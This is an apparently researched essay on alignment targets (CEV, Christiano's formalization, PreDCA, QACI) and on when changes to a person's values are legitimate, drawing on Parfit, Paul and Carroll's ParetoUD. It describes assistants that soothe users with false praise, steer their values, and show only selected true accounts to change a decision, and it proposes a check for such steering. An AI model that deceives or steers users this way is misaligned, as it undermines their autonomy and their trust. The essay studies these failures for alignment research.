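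Some critics want limits that extrapolated wishes can't override. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI should be aligned to, points out that coherent extrapolated volition would have an AI deceive people if it concluded that their idealised selves would endorse some kindly deception. The paper proposes requiring accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules as a minimum, whatever people want. That would prevent an assistant from telling Alice falsely that she has earned a burger. It would still allow the compliment if she really had eaten well all week, because the compliment would then be true.

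### Christiano's formalization

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term indirect normativity for the approach of specifying an AI's goal through a process that would identify it, such as someone's reflection, so that designers don't have to write the goal out themselves. *Indirect decision theory* puts the idea in a formula:

$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge world } w \text{ to be, after an idealised process of reflection.}$$

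The AI then chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected value of $U(w)$ given that it does $a$.

Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define such a goal precisely. His definition was meant to be code that would output the utility if run for an impossibly long time. The AI would never finish running it, and would act on its best estimate of the output.

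This approach fixes the person and the process of reflection as they are when the programmers finish the code. If the code describes a hypothetical Alice, nothing the assistant says to the living Alice can change what the hypothetical one concludes, so the assistant gets no credit for soothing the living one. The living Alice also can't correct the hypothetical one.

The AI may still be able to influence the hypothetical Alice indirectly. With a long time to think, she might try to predict the AI, which could then choose its behaviour with her predictions in mind so that she gives it an easy goal. Supporters reply that this can't happen if her reasoning takes no account of what the AI does. But it is harder to guarantee how she reasons than what she is shown.

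The definition also relies on what hypothetical people would decide in circumstances very unlike anyone's real ones, and an AI could become powerful before it could reason reliably about something so abstract. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, his proposal was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

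### PreDCA

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance, also places the target before the AI exists, but it infers the target from what a real person did. It has three steps:

1. The AI looks for its precursors, which are all the agents that could have prevented it from existing. The person who switched it on is one, and so is a cat that could have chewed through the power cable.
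2. It picks out the user by looking for a precursor that was causally very close to the AI's start and about as capable as a human.
3. It infers a utility function from what the user did before the AI existed, and maximises it.

The inference in the last step balances fit against simplicity:

$$\Pr[U] \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_\pi\,[\,U(\pi) \ge U(\pi_{\text{user}})\,]}$$

Here $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $U$. The denominator is the chance that a randomly chosen policy would score at least as well on $U$ as the user's did. A utility function is likely to be the user's if it is simple and few other policies would score as well on it as the user's did. Without the penalty for length, the best fit would always be a function that rewards only doing exactly what the user did.

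To see how this treats a weakness, suppose Alice chose between a healthy dinner and fast food on each of ten evenings, and that all 1,024 possible patterns are equally likely, though Kosoy's version would favour simpler policies. Suppose also that the hypothesis that Alice wants healthy dinners takes 6 bits to describe, and the hypothesis that she wants them except when she is tired takes 12.

If she was tired once and ate one burger, 11 of the 1,024 patterns would satisfy the simpler function at least as well as hers did, so that function's weight is $(1024/11) \times 2^{-6}$, or about 1.45. The longer function fits perfectly and has a weight of $1024 \times 2^{-12} = 0.25$, so the AI concludes that the burger was probably a mistake. If she was tired three times and ate three burgers, 176 patterns do at least as well by the simpler function. Its weight falls to about 0.09 while the longer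 function's stays at 0.25, so the AI concludes that she probably values fast food when she is tired.

Supporters of PreDCA hope that preferring simple functions will separate people's values from their biases, because biases take extra bits to describe. In this example, that works while the lapses are rare but fails once they form a pattern. A related criticism is that PreDCA takes its utility function from a flawed human brain rather than from what the person would value if they were wiser.

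PreDCA therefore fixes a ranking of outcomes, as revealed by the user's behaviour before the AI started. This is closer to a frozen verdict than what the other proposals fix. PreDCA would still allow the eggs, since an AI pursuing Alice's health would use the doctor's tests. But it has no step in which Alice reconsiders how much her health matters. The proposal would work only if satisfying present people left room for moral development, or if the resulting value lock-in turned out to be acceptable.

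### Question-answer counterfactual intervals

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, freezes a person's dispositions most directly. Before the AI pursues any goal, it sends the user a long file of random text. The user thinks about the file for a day and sends back an answer. The AI then works out what the answer would have been if the file had contained a question instead.

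Write $f(q)$ for the answer that the user would have given to question $q$. A question too hard for one day can go through a chain of days, in which each answer becomes the next question:

$$x_1 = f(q_0), \qquad x_{n+1} = f(x_n).$$

The chain stops when an answer begins with an agreed phrase announcing the final result. Every run begins with the same person opening the file on the same morning and finding notes from the previous run. The user lives through at most one of these days, and the rest are predictions.

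Leake and Persson, of the organisation Orthogonal, have written the proposal as mathematics. The AI considers many possible descriptions of the physical world and, in each, looks for simple, fast programs that can find the question file and replace it with another of the same length. It then looks for the user's answer in the altered world's future and reads it as a function that scores each possible action from 0 to 1. Several hypotheses about the file's location will fit, so the AI combines their scoring functions, perhaps by averaging, and takes an action that scores highly.

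This proposal fixes how one person would respond to any text during one day just before launch, without fixing any particular verdict. The AI can't gain by influencing the user afterwards, because that day is already over.

| Proposal | What it fixes | When | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A starting procedure for extrapolating people's wishes | At launch | The procedure itself, and the wishes it yields |
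| Christiano's formalization | A hypothetical person and a process of reflection | When programmers finish the code | Only the AI's estimate of the result |
| PreDCA | A utility function inferred from past actions | Before the AI exists | Only the AI's estimate of that function |
| QACI | A person's responses to any question over one interval | Just before the AI starts pursuing its goal | Only the AI's estimate of the answers |

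### Reflection is also a history of change

All of these proposals except PreDCA use the conclusions that someone would reach after long reflection, and reflection changes people. A designer who distrusts the changes Alice would undergo over ten years with an assistant has to explain why a thousand simulated years of thought would be safer. Removing the assistant removes one bad influence, but at least three other things could still distort her conclusions: the order in which she meets arguments, the errors that build up, and when she stops reflecting.

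Even if a person's starting values and disposition are fixed, the order in which she hears the same arguments can change her verdict. Let $x$ be the weight that Alice gives to her health, from 0 to 1, with the rest going to relaxed meals with friends. She starts at 0.5 and allows burgers whenever $x$ is below 0.5. One good argument supports giving all the weight to health, and another supports giving it all to meals with friends. Her disposition is to move halfway towards the conclusion of each argument she hears. If she hears the argument for health first, she moves to 0.75 and then back to 0.375, so she allows burgers. If she hears the argument for friends first, she moves to 0.25 and then to 0.625, so she doesn't.

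More reflection doesn't help this Alice. If she keeps going over the two arguments in turn, she ends up alternating between about 0.33 and 0.67, and the answer depends on when somebody stops her. With a different disposition, one that gave every argument equal weight regardless of when she heard it, she would finish at 0.5 in either order. So how much order matters depends on which dispositions the designer has frozen. People's values seem to depend a good deal on whom they happened to meet and what they read first, which suggests that the problem is real for humans.

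Errors are easiest to see in QACI. Restarting the same person every morning prevents them from growing tired or strange over centuries, but their notes can still go wrong. Suppose that each day the person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding a serious error that nobody later catches. Over 1,000 days, the chance of at least one such error is about 63 per cent. Running each day three times and keeping the majority's answer would cut this to about 0.3 per cent, but only if the three runs fail independently, and all three are runs of one person with the same weaknesses. If Alice yields to flattery, she might be swayed in all three runs by a note that congratulates its reader on her unusual insight. She could write that note herself, with no assistant involved. Using several different people, as QACI allows, would probably help more than repeating one.

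No choice of stopping point is neutral either. QACI leaves the decision to whoever is reading the notes when the chain ends, and that person's judgement may have drifted. A designer could instead set a limit of 1,000 days, but someone could always ask why it isn't 2,000, or why a second group shouldn't check the first group's work.

### Who chooses the procedure

Alice's own views can't reliably settle these questions. Her present views about how to reflect may be unsettled or conflicting, and a method based on them gives her no way to discover that they were mistaken. Using the views she would have after ideal reflection is circular, like asking a group to choose a voting system by using the best voting system, so the reflected Alice's approval can't settle the matter any more than the soothed Alice's could. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more generally that preferences about how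 to resolve conflicts between values are themselves values, and that people disagree about them too.

Full information is the most promising neutral standard, but it has limits. Suppose a food writer's memoir contains no false statements and reliably convinces its readers that good meals matter more than a long life. Alice would call this change corruption before reading the book and insight afterwards. She could know in advance exactly how the book would change her and still not know whether to read it. One proposed test is to distrust any influence that would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. The memoir might pass because it persuades by what it says, but Alice's love of her home town would fail because she would have loved another town if she had grown up there. If Alice knew everything, she might also be so different that her wishes would make no sense to her present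 self, which Yudkowsky calls distance.

Some philosophers ask why anyone should idealise at all. A new battery can make a kitchen scale more accurate because food has a weight that doesn't depend on the scale. But if Alice's attitudes are what make things valuable for her, there seems to be nothing for her improved attitudes to measure more accurately. This objection is weak in the egg and diamond cases, where a false belief led someone to choose badly by their own standards. It is stronger when reflection changes the standards themselves. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome* (2025) also criticises the assumption that a hypothetical, idealised state reflects people's values more truly than the preferences they now express.

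Defenders of idealisation can reply that different routes of reflection may lead to the same values. Perhaps the order in which Alice hears the arguments stops mattering once she has heard each one many times, and a designer only has to let the reflection run long enough. Nobody has shown that human values converge in this way, and *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes that AI should support human flourishing, declines to assume it. Some people would rely on convergence anyway, because they think that without a common endpoint no result is better than another and nothing is lost. But people with firm convictions can lose something. If Alice is certain that she should keep her promises to her friends, and a poorly understood process leads her to abandon that conviction, the result is worse by the only standards she now has. She has reason to prefer a cautious process that works on what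 she is unsure about and that she expects to leave her firm convictions alone.

Another reply is to accept that there may be no single answer and use whatever agreement exists. An assistant could simulate Alice's reflection many times, with the arguments in different orders. The simulated Alices might disagree about burgers but all agree that she shouldn't starve herself or stop seeing her friends. A warning that nearly all of them give deserves attention even if they disagree about everything else. This fits Yudkowsky's rule that an AI should listen more readily to a "no" than to a "yes". If the simulated Alices split on a question, her dispositions don't settle it.

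On this approach the simulated Alices are advisers, and someone still has to decide how much to defer to them. One could object that this decision would be arbitrary because no further standard guides it. But Alice's ordinary values also began with a temperament and an upbringing she didn't choose, and few people think this makes them worthless. Relying on frozen dispositions is well justified when they correct a belief, as with the eggs, because the early Alice would have agreed as soon as she heard the news. The further the extrapolation goes beyond what she would readily accept, the more its result depends on someone else's choice of inputs, their order and when to stop.

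## Judging a change of values: approval by the earlier self or the later self

Whatever a designer freezes, Alice will go on changing, and her assistant needs a way to tell which changes to respect and perhaps help along. The obvious people to consult are the Alice who has not yet changed and the Alice who has. Suppose a change takes someone from cognitive state $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$. There are four natural tests of whether the change is legitimate:

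- **Earlier approval.** The person in $\theta_0$, on hearing how the change would happen and what she would value afterwards, prefers it to staying as she is.
- **Later approval.** The person in $\theta_1$, looking back, prefers having changed.
- **Joint approval.** Both of them approve.
- **Sound process.** The change came about in an acceptable way, whatever either self thinks of the result.

### Four changes

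A student enrols in a law degree because she wants to be rich. After three years of lectures and arguments with classmates, she cares more about prisoners' rights than about money, and she takes a job at a third of the salary she had planned on. She would have studied accountancy if someone had described this future to her on her first day, and she is now glad that nobody did.

A gambler wants to lose his urge to bet. He joins a support group, and after a year of meetings the urge has gone.

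A man with back pain joins an online group. Its members gradually persuade him that doctors are hiding the cure, and they shame him whenever he reads anything from outside the group. His earlier self would have been appalled, but he is now grateful to them.

A woman with a dull job and few friends takes a pill that makes her permanently content with whatever she has. Her doctor described the effect accurately beforehand. She never regrets taking it, and she stops looking for better work.

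The last column of the table relies on ordinary judgement, because "sound" has no definition yet.

| Change | Earlier self approves | Later self approves | Both approve | Sound process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education (law student) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recovery (gambler) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recruitment (man with back pain) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Contentment pill | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

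Later approval doesn't distinguish the four cases, because all four people are glad they changed. Earlier approval allows the gambler's recovery and rules out the recruitment, but it also rules out the student's change and allows the pill. Joint approval gives the same results as earlier approval, since no later self objects. Only the last column gives different results for the student and the recruit. Some people would dispute its result for the pill because they think a competent adult may take whatever she likes.

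At breakfast, a gambler may want to be rid of his urge to gamble, but at midnight in the casino he wants another hour. Whether he approves of the urge depends on when he is asked, so a designer who records the breakfast answer has already ranked his morning state of mind above his midnight one.

### What the earlier self cannot know

A person can approve a change of values in advance only if someone can tell her what to expect. The philosopher L. A. Paul denies that this is always possible. She calls an experience transformative if it both teaches people what something is like, which they could not have learned without it, and alters their core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time probably does only the first. Becoming a parent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives as Paul's standard case, does both.

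In *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines a person with a single chance to become a modern vampire, one that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All of the person's friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they call it the best thing ever. Their reports are some evidence, but they describe an experience the person has never had, and they come from people who now have vampires' preferences.

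Several philosophers reply that people can know a good deal in advance. Harman argues that raising a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives some evidence of what parenthood is like. Zimmerman and Ullman found that people can make informed decisions about unfamiliar things. For instance, someone who has eaten green and red grapes can make a reasonable guess about a yellow one. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue against Paul in *Expecting the Unexpected* that people can estimate the value of an experience without yet knowing what it is like.

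Paul replies to Harman that someone with similar enough experience may already have been transformed, so parenthood would no longer be transformative for her. This protects the definition, but it means fewer experiences count as transformative. Moss defends Paul's conclusion differently. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't conclude that she has a one-half chance of finding birth miraculous. Likewise, people facing a large change of values may not know which of their traits put them in such a subgroup.

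Better forecasts would not make earlier approval a good test, though the critics are probably right that ignorance is usually partial. The law student would have refused even with a perfect description of her future, because she would have judged it by how much money it brought. More information would remove her uncertainty about the later life but would not change her standards. An assistant that always waited for earlier approval would block her new career and cause the harms that come with freezing someone's values.

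Judging a change by the earlier self's approval can also allow too much. Derek, the would-be poet, approved beforehand of a life he later hated. And an AI that needs a person's approval before changing them has a reason to influence their answer, for instance by describing the change as attractively as possible.

### When the change produces its own approval

Judging by later approval has supporters outside AI. A nudge presents options in a way that steers people without forbidding anything, such as putting employees in a pension scheme unless they opt out. In *As Judged by Themselves*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2016) argues that when only the chooser's welfare is at stake, nudges should make choosers better off by their own judgement. This standard seems to respect people, because they are best placed to know how their choices turned out.

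But a nudge can also affect how the person judges the result. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and has no interest in switching. In a parallel world, her employer enrols her in an expensive plan with generous cover, and she likes that one just as much. Mary approves of whichever plan she is given, so her approval gives her employer no reason to choose one over the other.

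Sunstein (2017), in *‘Better Off, as Judged by Themselves’*, separates such cases from two easier kinds: those where people already know what they want and the nudge helps them find it, and those where they lack self-control and the nudge supplies it. Alice's first request is a self-control problem. Soothing her is more like the case of Mary's health plans, because the treatment produces the approval.

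Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, extend the point to transformative choices. Someone who has a child may be happy with that choice, but she might have been equally happy with the choice not to have one. Asking people to judge for themselves then gives no single answer. They allow that a direct measure of welfare might settle such cases, despite serious questions about whether the goods of two different lives can be measured on one scale. A designer who used such a measure would need to defend it, since the decision would no longer rest on either self's approval.

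The problem is worse with an AI than with an employer, because an AI can search for whichever change produces the most approval. Suppose that everyone who becomes a vampire recommends it, whether or not it was good for them. Even a thousand recommendations would then be no evidence that becoming a vampire is good for people. Similarly, if an assistant soothes people, a thousand contented users are no evidence that it is good for them.

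The later self's disapproval is more informative than approval. When Derek comes to hate being a poet, the change has failed even by the standards he has after it. Regret isn't conclusive, since someone in a low mood may regret everything, but it is hard to argue that the AI sought it. Designers could therefore treat a later self's objection as a warning without treating contentment as a defence. Whether the later self may also give the assistant orders is a separate question.

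### Requiring every self to agree

Joint approval consults the two selves on either side of one change. Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule called ParetoUD, which consults every cognitive state that the AI could bring about. UD stands for unambiguous desirability. With $V_\theta(\pi)$ again standing for the expected total that policy $\pi$ earns on the scores of the self in state $\theta$, a policy is unambiguously desirable if

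$$V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Every self must find the policy at least as good as having the AI do nothing. Doing nothing always meets this condition, so a second condition requires the AI to choose something better where it exists. The AI must choose a policy that is Pareto efficient among those that meet the first condition, meaning that no other such policy is at least as good for every self and better for at least one.

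Bob's case shows how strict this is. Let $n$ be the expected number of steps, out of five, at which the system shows him conspiracy content. With the same scores as before, the totals for natural and influenced Bob are

$$V_{\text{natural}} = -100n + 10(5-n) = 50 - 110n,$$

$$V_{\text{influenced}} = 100n - 100(5-n) = -500 + 200n.$$

Inaction scores 50 by natural Bob's values and −500 by his later self's. Natural Bob scores any $n$ above zero below 50, so he vetoes everything except inaction, including policies that show the content only occasionally or at random. Diana's case has the same numbers, so her trainer is never allowed to nudge her.

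Action can pass when the selves disagree less. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor either way. All of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. With invented scores:

| What the AI does | Stuck Taylor | Taylor as a cook | Taylor as a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
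| Encourages cooking | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Encourages teaching | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Both kinds of encouragement pass, and neither is better than the other for every self, so ParetoUD permits both and rules out inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that rules for fair division between people might be adapted to share the gains between selves.

One advantage of this approach is that it never compares one self's scores with another's. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person's original self scores inaction at 5 and being influenced at 0, while the changed self scores them at 25 and 20. Both would rather the AI left them alone. Yet over five steps, real-time reward gives 25 for inaction and 85 for influencing the person four times and then stopping, because the changed self gives higher scores to everything. ParetoUD rules out the influence, in line with both selves' preferences. Of the eight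 objectives they compare, only ParetoUD guarantees that no self ends up worse off, by its own scores, than if the system had not existed.

The drawback is that one unusual self can block what all the others want. Suppose an AI tutor could, if it behaved very badly, make a pupil so afraid of failure that he would rate every lesson as worse than no lesson. Because the tutor could produce this fearful self, that self gets a veto over good lessons, even if the tutor would never produce it. A more capable AI can produce more possible selves, each with a veto. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction will often be the only policy that passes. They think this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system.

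Unanimity doesn't guarantee a good change either. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always falls one unit short of his aim. An AI can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. The original Charlie's score for his day rises from −1 to 0. The anxious Charlie scores the same day at −5, mostly because of the worry, but he too would rather drink two units than one. The policy therefore passes the unanimity test, but Carroll and colleagues mark it as hard to assess. Their model can't directly record what either Charlie thinks of being made anxious.

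ParetoUD also needs an option that meaningfully counts as doing nothing. Mary's employer doesn't have one, because even a form with no plan selected is a way of presenting the options. Whether the designer treats the cheap plan or the generous plan as inaction, the Mary who has grown used to that plan can veto the other.

### Judging how the change came about

The student and the recruit differ in how they changed, which a ranking of preferences doesn't record. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in such a ranking whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. They want AI systems to also represent the reasons behind values. One of their proposals is to count a new value as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one. The student could say that her idea of a good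 career left out what lawyers do for their clients, but the recruit could also say that his trust in doctors left out their motives. Somebody still has to decide which omission is real. Edelman and colleagues describe their wider approach as still mostly theoretical.

Roughly, the philosopher John Christman holds that a desire is a person's own if she would not reject it on learning how it arose, provided that she reflects without self-deception and nothing impairs her ability to reflect. In an earlier version, he asked whether she resisted the development of the desire, or would have if she had paid attention to that process. He later asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire when she considered its history.

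This test is more demanding than later approval. The recruit may love his new beliefs and still be disturbed to learn that the group had a script for isolating newcomers. The student can learn exactly how her lectures and classmates changed her and not mind. But the recruit might reply that the group had to isolate him because the newspapers were lying. His approval then counts only if he can still reflect clearly, and a judge who infers from his conclusion that he can't is assuming what the test was supposed to establish. Independent evidence would help, such as whether he can still state the other side's case or spend a week away from the group.

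The pill case depends even more on that requirement. The woman already knows where her contentment came from and is content about that too, so she passes the test unless the contentment itself impairs her reflection. There is a good case that it does, because the test requires her to be able to feel dissatisfied with something she learns, and the pill has removed that ability.

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann provisionally distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes of values by considering how far the person determined the process themselves and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. She uses "legitimate" much as political philosophers do when they ask whether a government came to power properly, whatever its policies.

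In each of Ammann's three examples, a person comes to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts, free to stop at any time. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommender keeps serving and becomes obsessed. Ammann considers Daniel's change largely legitimate and Elsa's largely illegitimate. Finley's falls somewhere between, because Finley chose to watch but had no prior interest in jazz, and the recommender may exploit compulsive habits for profit.

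Daniel's suspicion also offers a way round the limits of earlier approval. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls reasons like his proleptic, meaning that they rest on a value he only partly grasps so far. He only has to approve of finding out more, with the option to stop, not of his future tastes. The law student could have met this condition on her first day, and an assistant could reasonably help someone explore on those terms.

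On this account, the support group is acceptable but the online group is not. The woman chose the pill freely but can't reconsider once it takes effect, so her case meets only half of the condition. Compulsory schooling is a difficult case because a child has little power to stop it. Ammann says that self-determination alone is not a complete account, and names parenting and education as unresolved cases.

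### Binding a future self

Suppose the support group fails and the gambler signs himself into a clinic that will not release him for 28 days, whatever he says. He begs to leave on day nine, but when he walks out on day 28 he no longer feels the urge to gamble, and he thanks the staff.

By Ammann's standard, he determined the process himself when he signed, but by day nine he can't stop it. If he must be able to stop it throughout, the clinic's treatment is illegitimate, and so is any help with self-control that works only because the person can't back out. That conclusion seems wrong. If signing is enough, the treatment is legitimate, but so is a contract by which someone knowingly hands herself over to a sect for life.

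A better reading is probably that people may give up control for a while if the process returns it to them. The clinic returns it after 28 days, when the gambler can judge better than he could on arrival, while the sect and the pill never return it. This reading still has difficulty with ordinary life, because becoming a parent can't be undone, yet few people would call the resulting change of values illegitimate. Perhaps permanence matters less when the person can still criticise what has happened to her, as most parents can.

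Christman's condition gives a similar result through different reasoning. The gambler resisted on day nine, but his craving was impairing his reflection, so his protest doesn't count against the treatment. Once he has recovered, he learns nothing about his treatment that would make him reject the result. But this judgment can't be made until day 28, so an assistant deciding on day nine whether to unlock the door can only predict it. If the assistant predicts that a longer stay will make him more grateful, it also has a reason to extend the stay.

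Alice's original request has no end date, so unlike the clinic it never returns control to her.

### Choosing which true facts to show

Both process tests deal well with drugs, cults and lies. They have more trouble with an AI that tells the truth selectively.

Suppose Alice is thinking of leaving the city to run a small farm. She can't know what the life would be like, so she asks her assistant about people who have tried it. Of 100 such people, 20 are glad they moved and 80 regret it. The assistant shows her ten honest accounts, all from the 20 who are glad.

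Before reading, Alice thought it equally likely that 80 per cent of such people are glad and that 20 per cent are. If she takes the ten accounts for a random sample, each is four times as likely under the first possibility as under the second. Together they multiply the odds by $4^{10}$, so she ends up believing, at odds of more than a million to one, that 80 per cent are glad, which is false. If she had known that the assistant would show her only happy farmers, the ten accounts should not have changed her odds, because there are enough happy farmers to fill the list under either possibility. She moves to a farm, and after two years of farming she values quiet and self-reliance far more than she used to.

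The later Alice approves of the change, but whether she meets Christman's condition depends on how someone describes to her how it came about. She would have nothing to object to if told that she read ten true accounts and thought them over carefully, but she might well object if told that the assistant passed over 80 unhappy farmers. Both descriptions are accurate, so the test needs a rule about which details to include, and it would be unwise to let the assistant write the description.

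Ammann's condition has a similar gap. Alice started the search and could have stopped reading or asked for other views at any point, but she had no reason to, because the process looked fine to her. The ability to stop or redirect a process protects people only if they know enough about it to want to. If an AI supplies the information, they would also have to know how it chose what to show them.

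Disclosure would help, and so would letting Alice ask for the ten unhappiest farmers. But the selection still could not be neutral, since no assistant can show everything and a random sample may not suit her. She might learn more from people with similar savings and bad knees, for the reason Moss gives about childbirth, but then someone has to decide which people resemble her. Even if she approves each selection, a long series of them could change her values a great deal.

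Edelman and colleagues warn that when a system works out someone's values through a long conversation, it also becomes difficult to separate her own preferences from suggestions she merely accepted. If Alice says at the end that self-reliance has always mattered to her, the assistant may have suggested the phrase.

Developers could check for steering by giving copies of the assistant opposite goals and comparing the accounts they choose. If the copy told to keep Alice in the city shows her only unhappy farmers, its goal is determining what she sees. But an assistant may have learned to choose cheerful stories because they keep people reading, in which case both copies would show her the same ten happy farmers. To detect this bias, a developer would have to compare those ten accounts with the full hundred they were chosen from.

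## Deciding whether a changed person keeps the principal's authority

Suppose the assistant has soothed Alice for two years, and its developers decide that her new values are a poor target for it. Alice still gives it instructions, and she tells it to order a burger, delete her old instructions or switch itself off. An endorsement test, or any other test, might show that her values changed in a bad way, but that wouldn't settle whether the assistant must obey her. The developers also have to decide whether someone can change so much that she no longer counts as the principal.

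### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) distinguishes two relations between a person at one time and the same person at another. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. Psychological continuity is a chain of such links. A woman who remembers nothing of a day twenty years ago is not connected to it by memory, but her memory is still continuous with that day if, on every day since, she remembered the day before.

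In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit adds lasting beliefs and desires to the list of links and defines the chain more exactly. A person is strongly connected to herself on the previous day if she has at least half as many direct links to that earlier self as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a typical person has 1,000 links to the day before, and that each year Alice loses a tenth of her remaining links to any given day. After one year she has 900 links to that day, and after twenty years about 122. Yet each morning she has about 1,000 links to the previous day, so an unbroken chain makes her fully continuous with the Alice of twenty years ago, even though she is barely connected to her.

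Parfit thinks that a person's survival consists in facts like these, much as a nation's survival does. Once historians know how far the Norman Conquest disrupted England's people and institutions, they have nothing further to discover about whether the old nation survived. He then assumes that when a morally important relation holds to a lesser degree, people can more plausibly claim that it matters less. For example, most people think they owe less to a remote cousin than to a sister. But he says his view of identity only makes such claims more plausible and doesn't entail them, so someone could accept the whole account and still hold that Alice keeps all her authority at 122 links.

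### The young Russian

In Parfit's best-known case about commitment, a young Russian of the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he later begs her to agree. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as a later self, not as him. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

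The person who received a promise can usually release the person who made it, and Parfit accepts this whatever the promise was about, as long as nothing clouds the recipient's judgement. A smoker who made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes can't release the friend while begging for one, because addiction clouds his judgement. The Russian is calm and sane, so if his wife is still bound, it must be because the man who could release her has, in some sense, ceased to exist. Parfit finds it understandable that she might think this. She may feel that she has obligations to two different people, and that doing as her husband now asks would betray the young man she married.

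Beck (1989) replies in *Parfit and the Russians* that this reasoning proves too much. If one self can't make commitments for another, the young Russian had no right to sign away land that only his later self would own. His wife has also aged some twenty years, which weakens both her connection to the woman who promised and her obligation. Her husband has lost his socialism but kept some of his memories, projects and traits. She made her promise to the whole young man, so the older one should keep some power to release her from it. Beck says it is "anybody's guess" whether her remaining duty outweighs his remaining power. He adds that if losing one's ideals is like dying, she is now a widow and no longer the wife whose consent the document requires.

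Beck's objections imply that the wife has partial duties to both the young man and the older one. Many readers will still think she should refuse the older man, but their sympathy may have little to do with connectedness. Suppose instead that a young aristocrat makes his wife promise never to let him give his land away, and then becomes a socialist at forty. He has changed just as much, yet few people would admire her for keeping the promise. Readers who side with the first wife and against the second are probably judging the men's ideals, or thinking of what the peasants are owed regardless of any promise.

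An AI that holds a similar instruction differs from the wife in several ways:

- It can store the instruction word for word and apply it unchanged twenty years later, so Beck's point about her ageing doesn't carry over directly. But its developer may have replaced the underlying model several times by then, leaving nothing but the text.
- In Parfit's story, the wife doesn't cause her husband's loss of faith. An assistant may have caused the change that it then cites as grounds for disobeying.
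- She can block the revocation of one document. An assistant may handle someone's shopping, messages and money, so its refusals could affect most of that person's life.
- She made a promise because he asked for one. An assistant that follows a fixed snapshot may hold Alice to values that she never asked anyone to protect.

### Advance directives in dementia

Doctors and families can face this conflict when a patient has an advance directive, a document written while the patient could still make decisions that states how others should treat them if they lose that ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes two standards for deciding on a patient's behalf. Under substituted judgement, the decision-maker tries to make the choice the patient would have made. Under the best-interests standard, they choose what would in general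 be good for the patient. Precedent autonomy is the special case of substituted judgement in which the patient had already made the decision, anticipating the present circumstances.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended precedent autonomy with the example of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems thoroughly happy. Suppose that years ago she signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she might get once she had dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure. Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music or food, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life go better or worse by a person's own convictions. Bae's *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives* explains that Dworkin generally ranked critical interests higher, so he argued for respecting Margo's directive. According to *Who decides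 now?* (2025), an article in the student newspaper The Justice, he also argued that a person with dementia can't form new critical interests but keeps the old ones, so the directive helps her live a life she has authored herself.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 by defending Margo's present interests. Margo enjoys her days, and following the directive would deprive her of them for the sake of concerns she no longer has. Dresser also doubted that most people care about the shape of their lives as a whole as much as Dworkin supposed. People who sign such directives may know little about living with dementia, and by the time they have it they can no longer revise the directives.

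Dresser's side can also argue from connectedness, the deep ties that give people reason to care about their own futures. The philosopher Jeff McMahan appeals to these ties and agrees with Dworkin about directives. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that McMahan's own view should lead him to conclude that nobody should follow the directive, because the patient is at best weakly connected to the person who signed it.

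In the Russian's case, by contrast, weak connectedness was the reason for keeping an instruction in force. Both arguments assume that one self can't act for another. If so, the older Russian can't cancel a promise made to the younger one, and the younger Margo can't refuse treatment for the older one. An AI therefore can't decide whether to keep an old instruction just by finding that someone is barely connected to her earlier self. It also needs to know whom the instruction affects. The Russian's instruction concerned land that the peasants would live on, while Margo's concerns her own survival and Alice's concerns her own dinner. When the burden falls on the later self, weak connectedness counts against the instruction.

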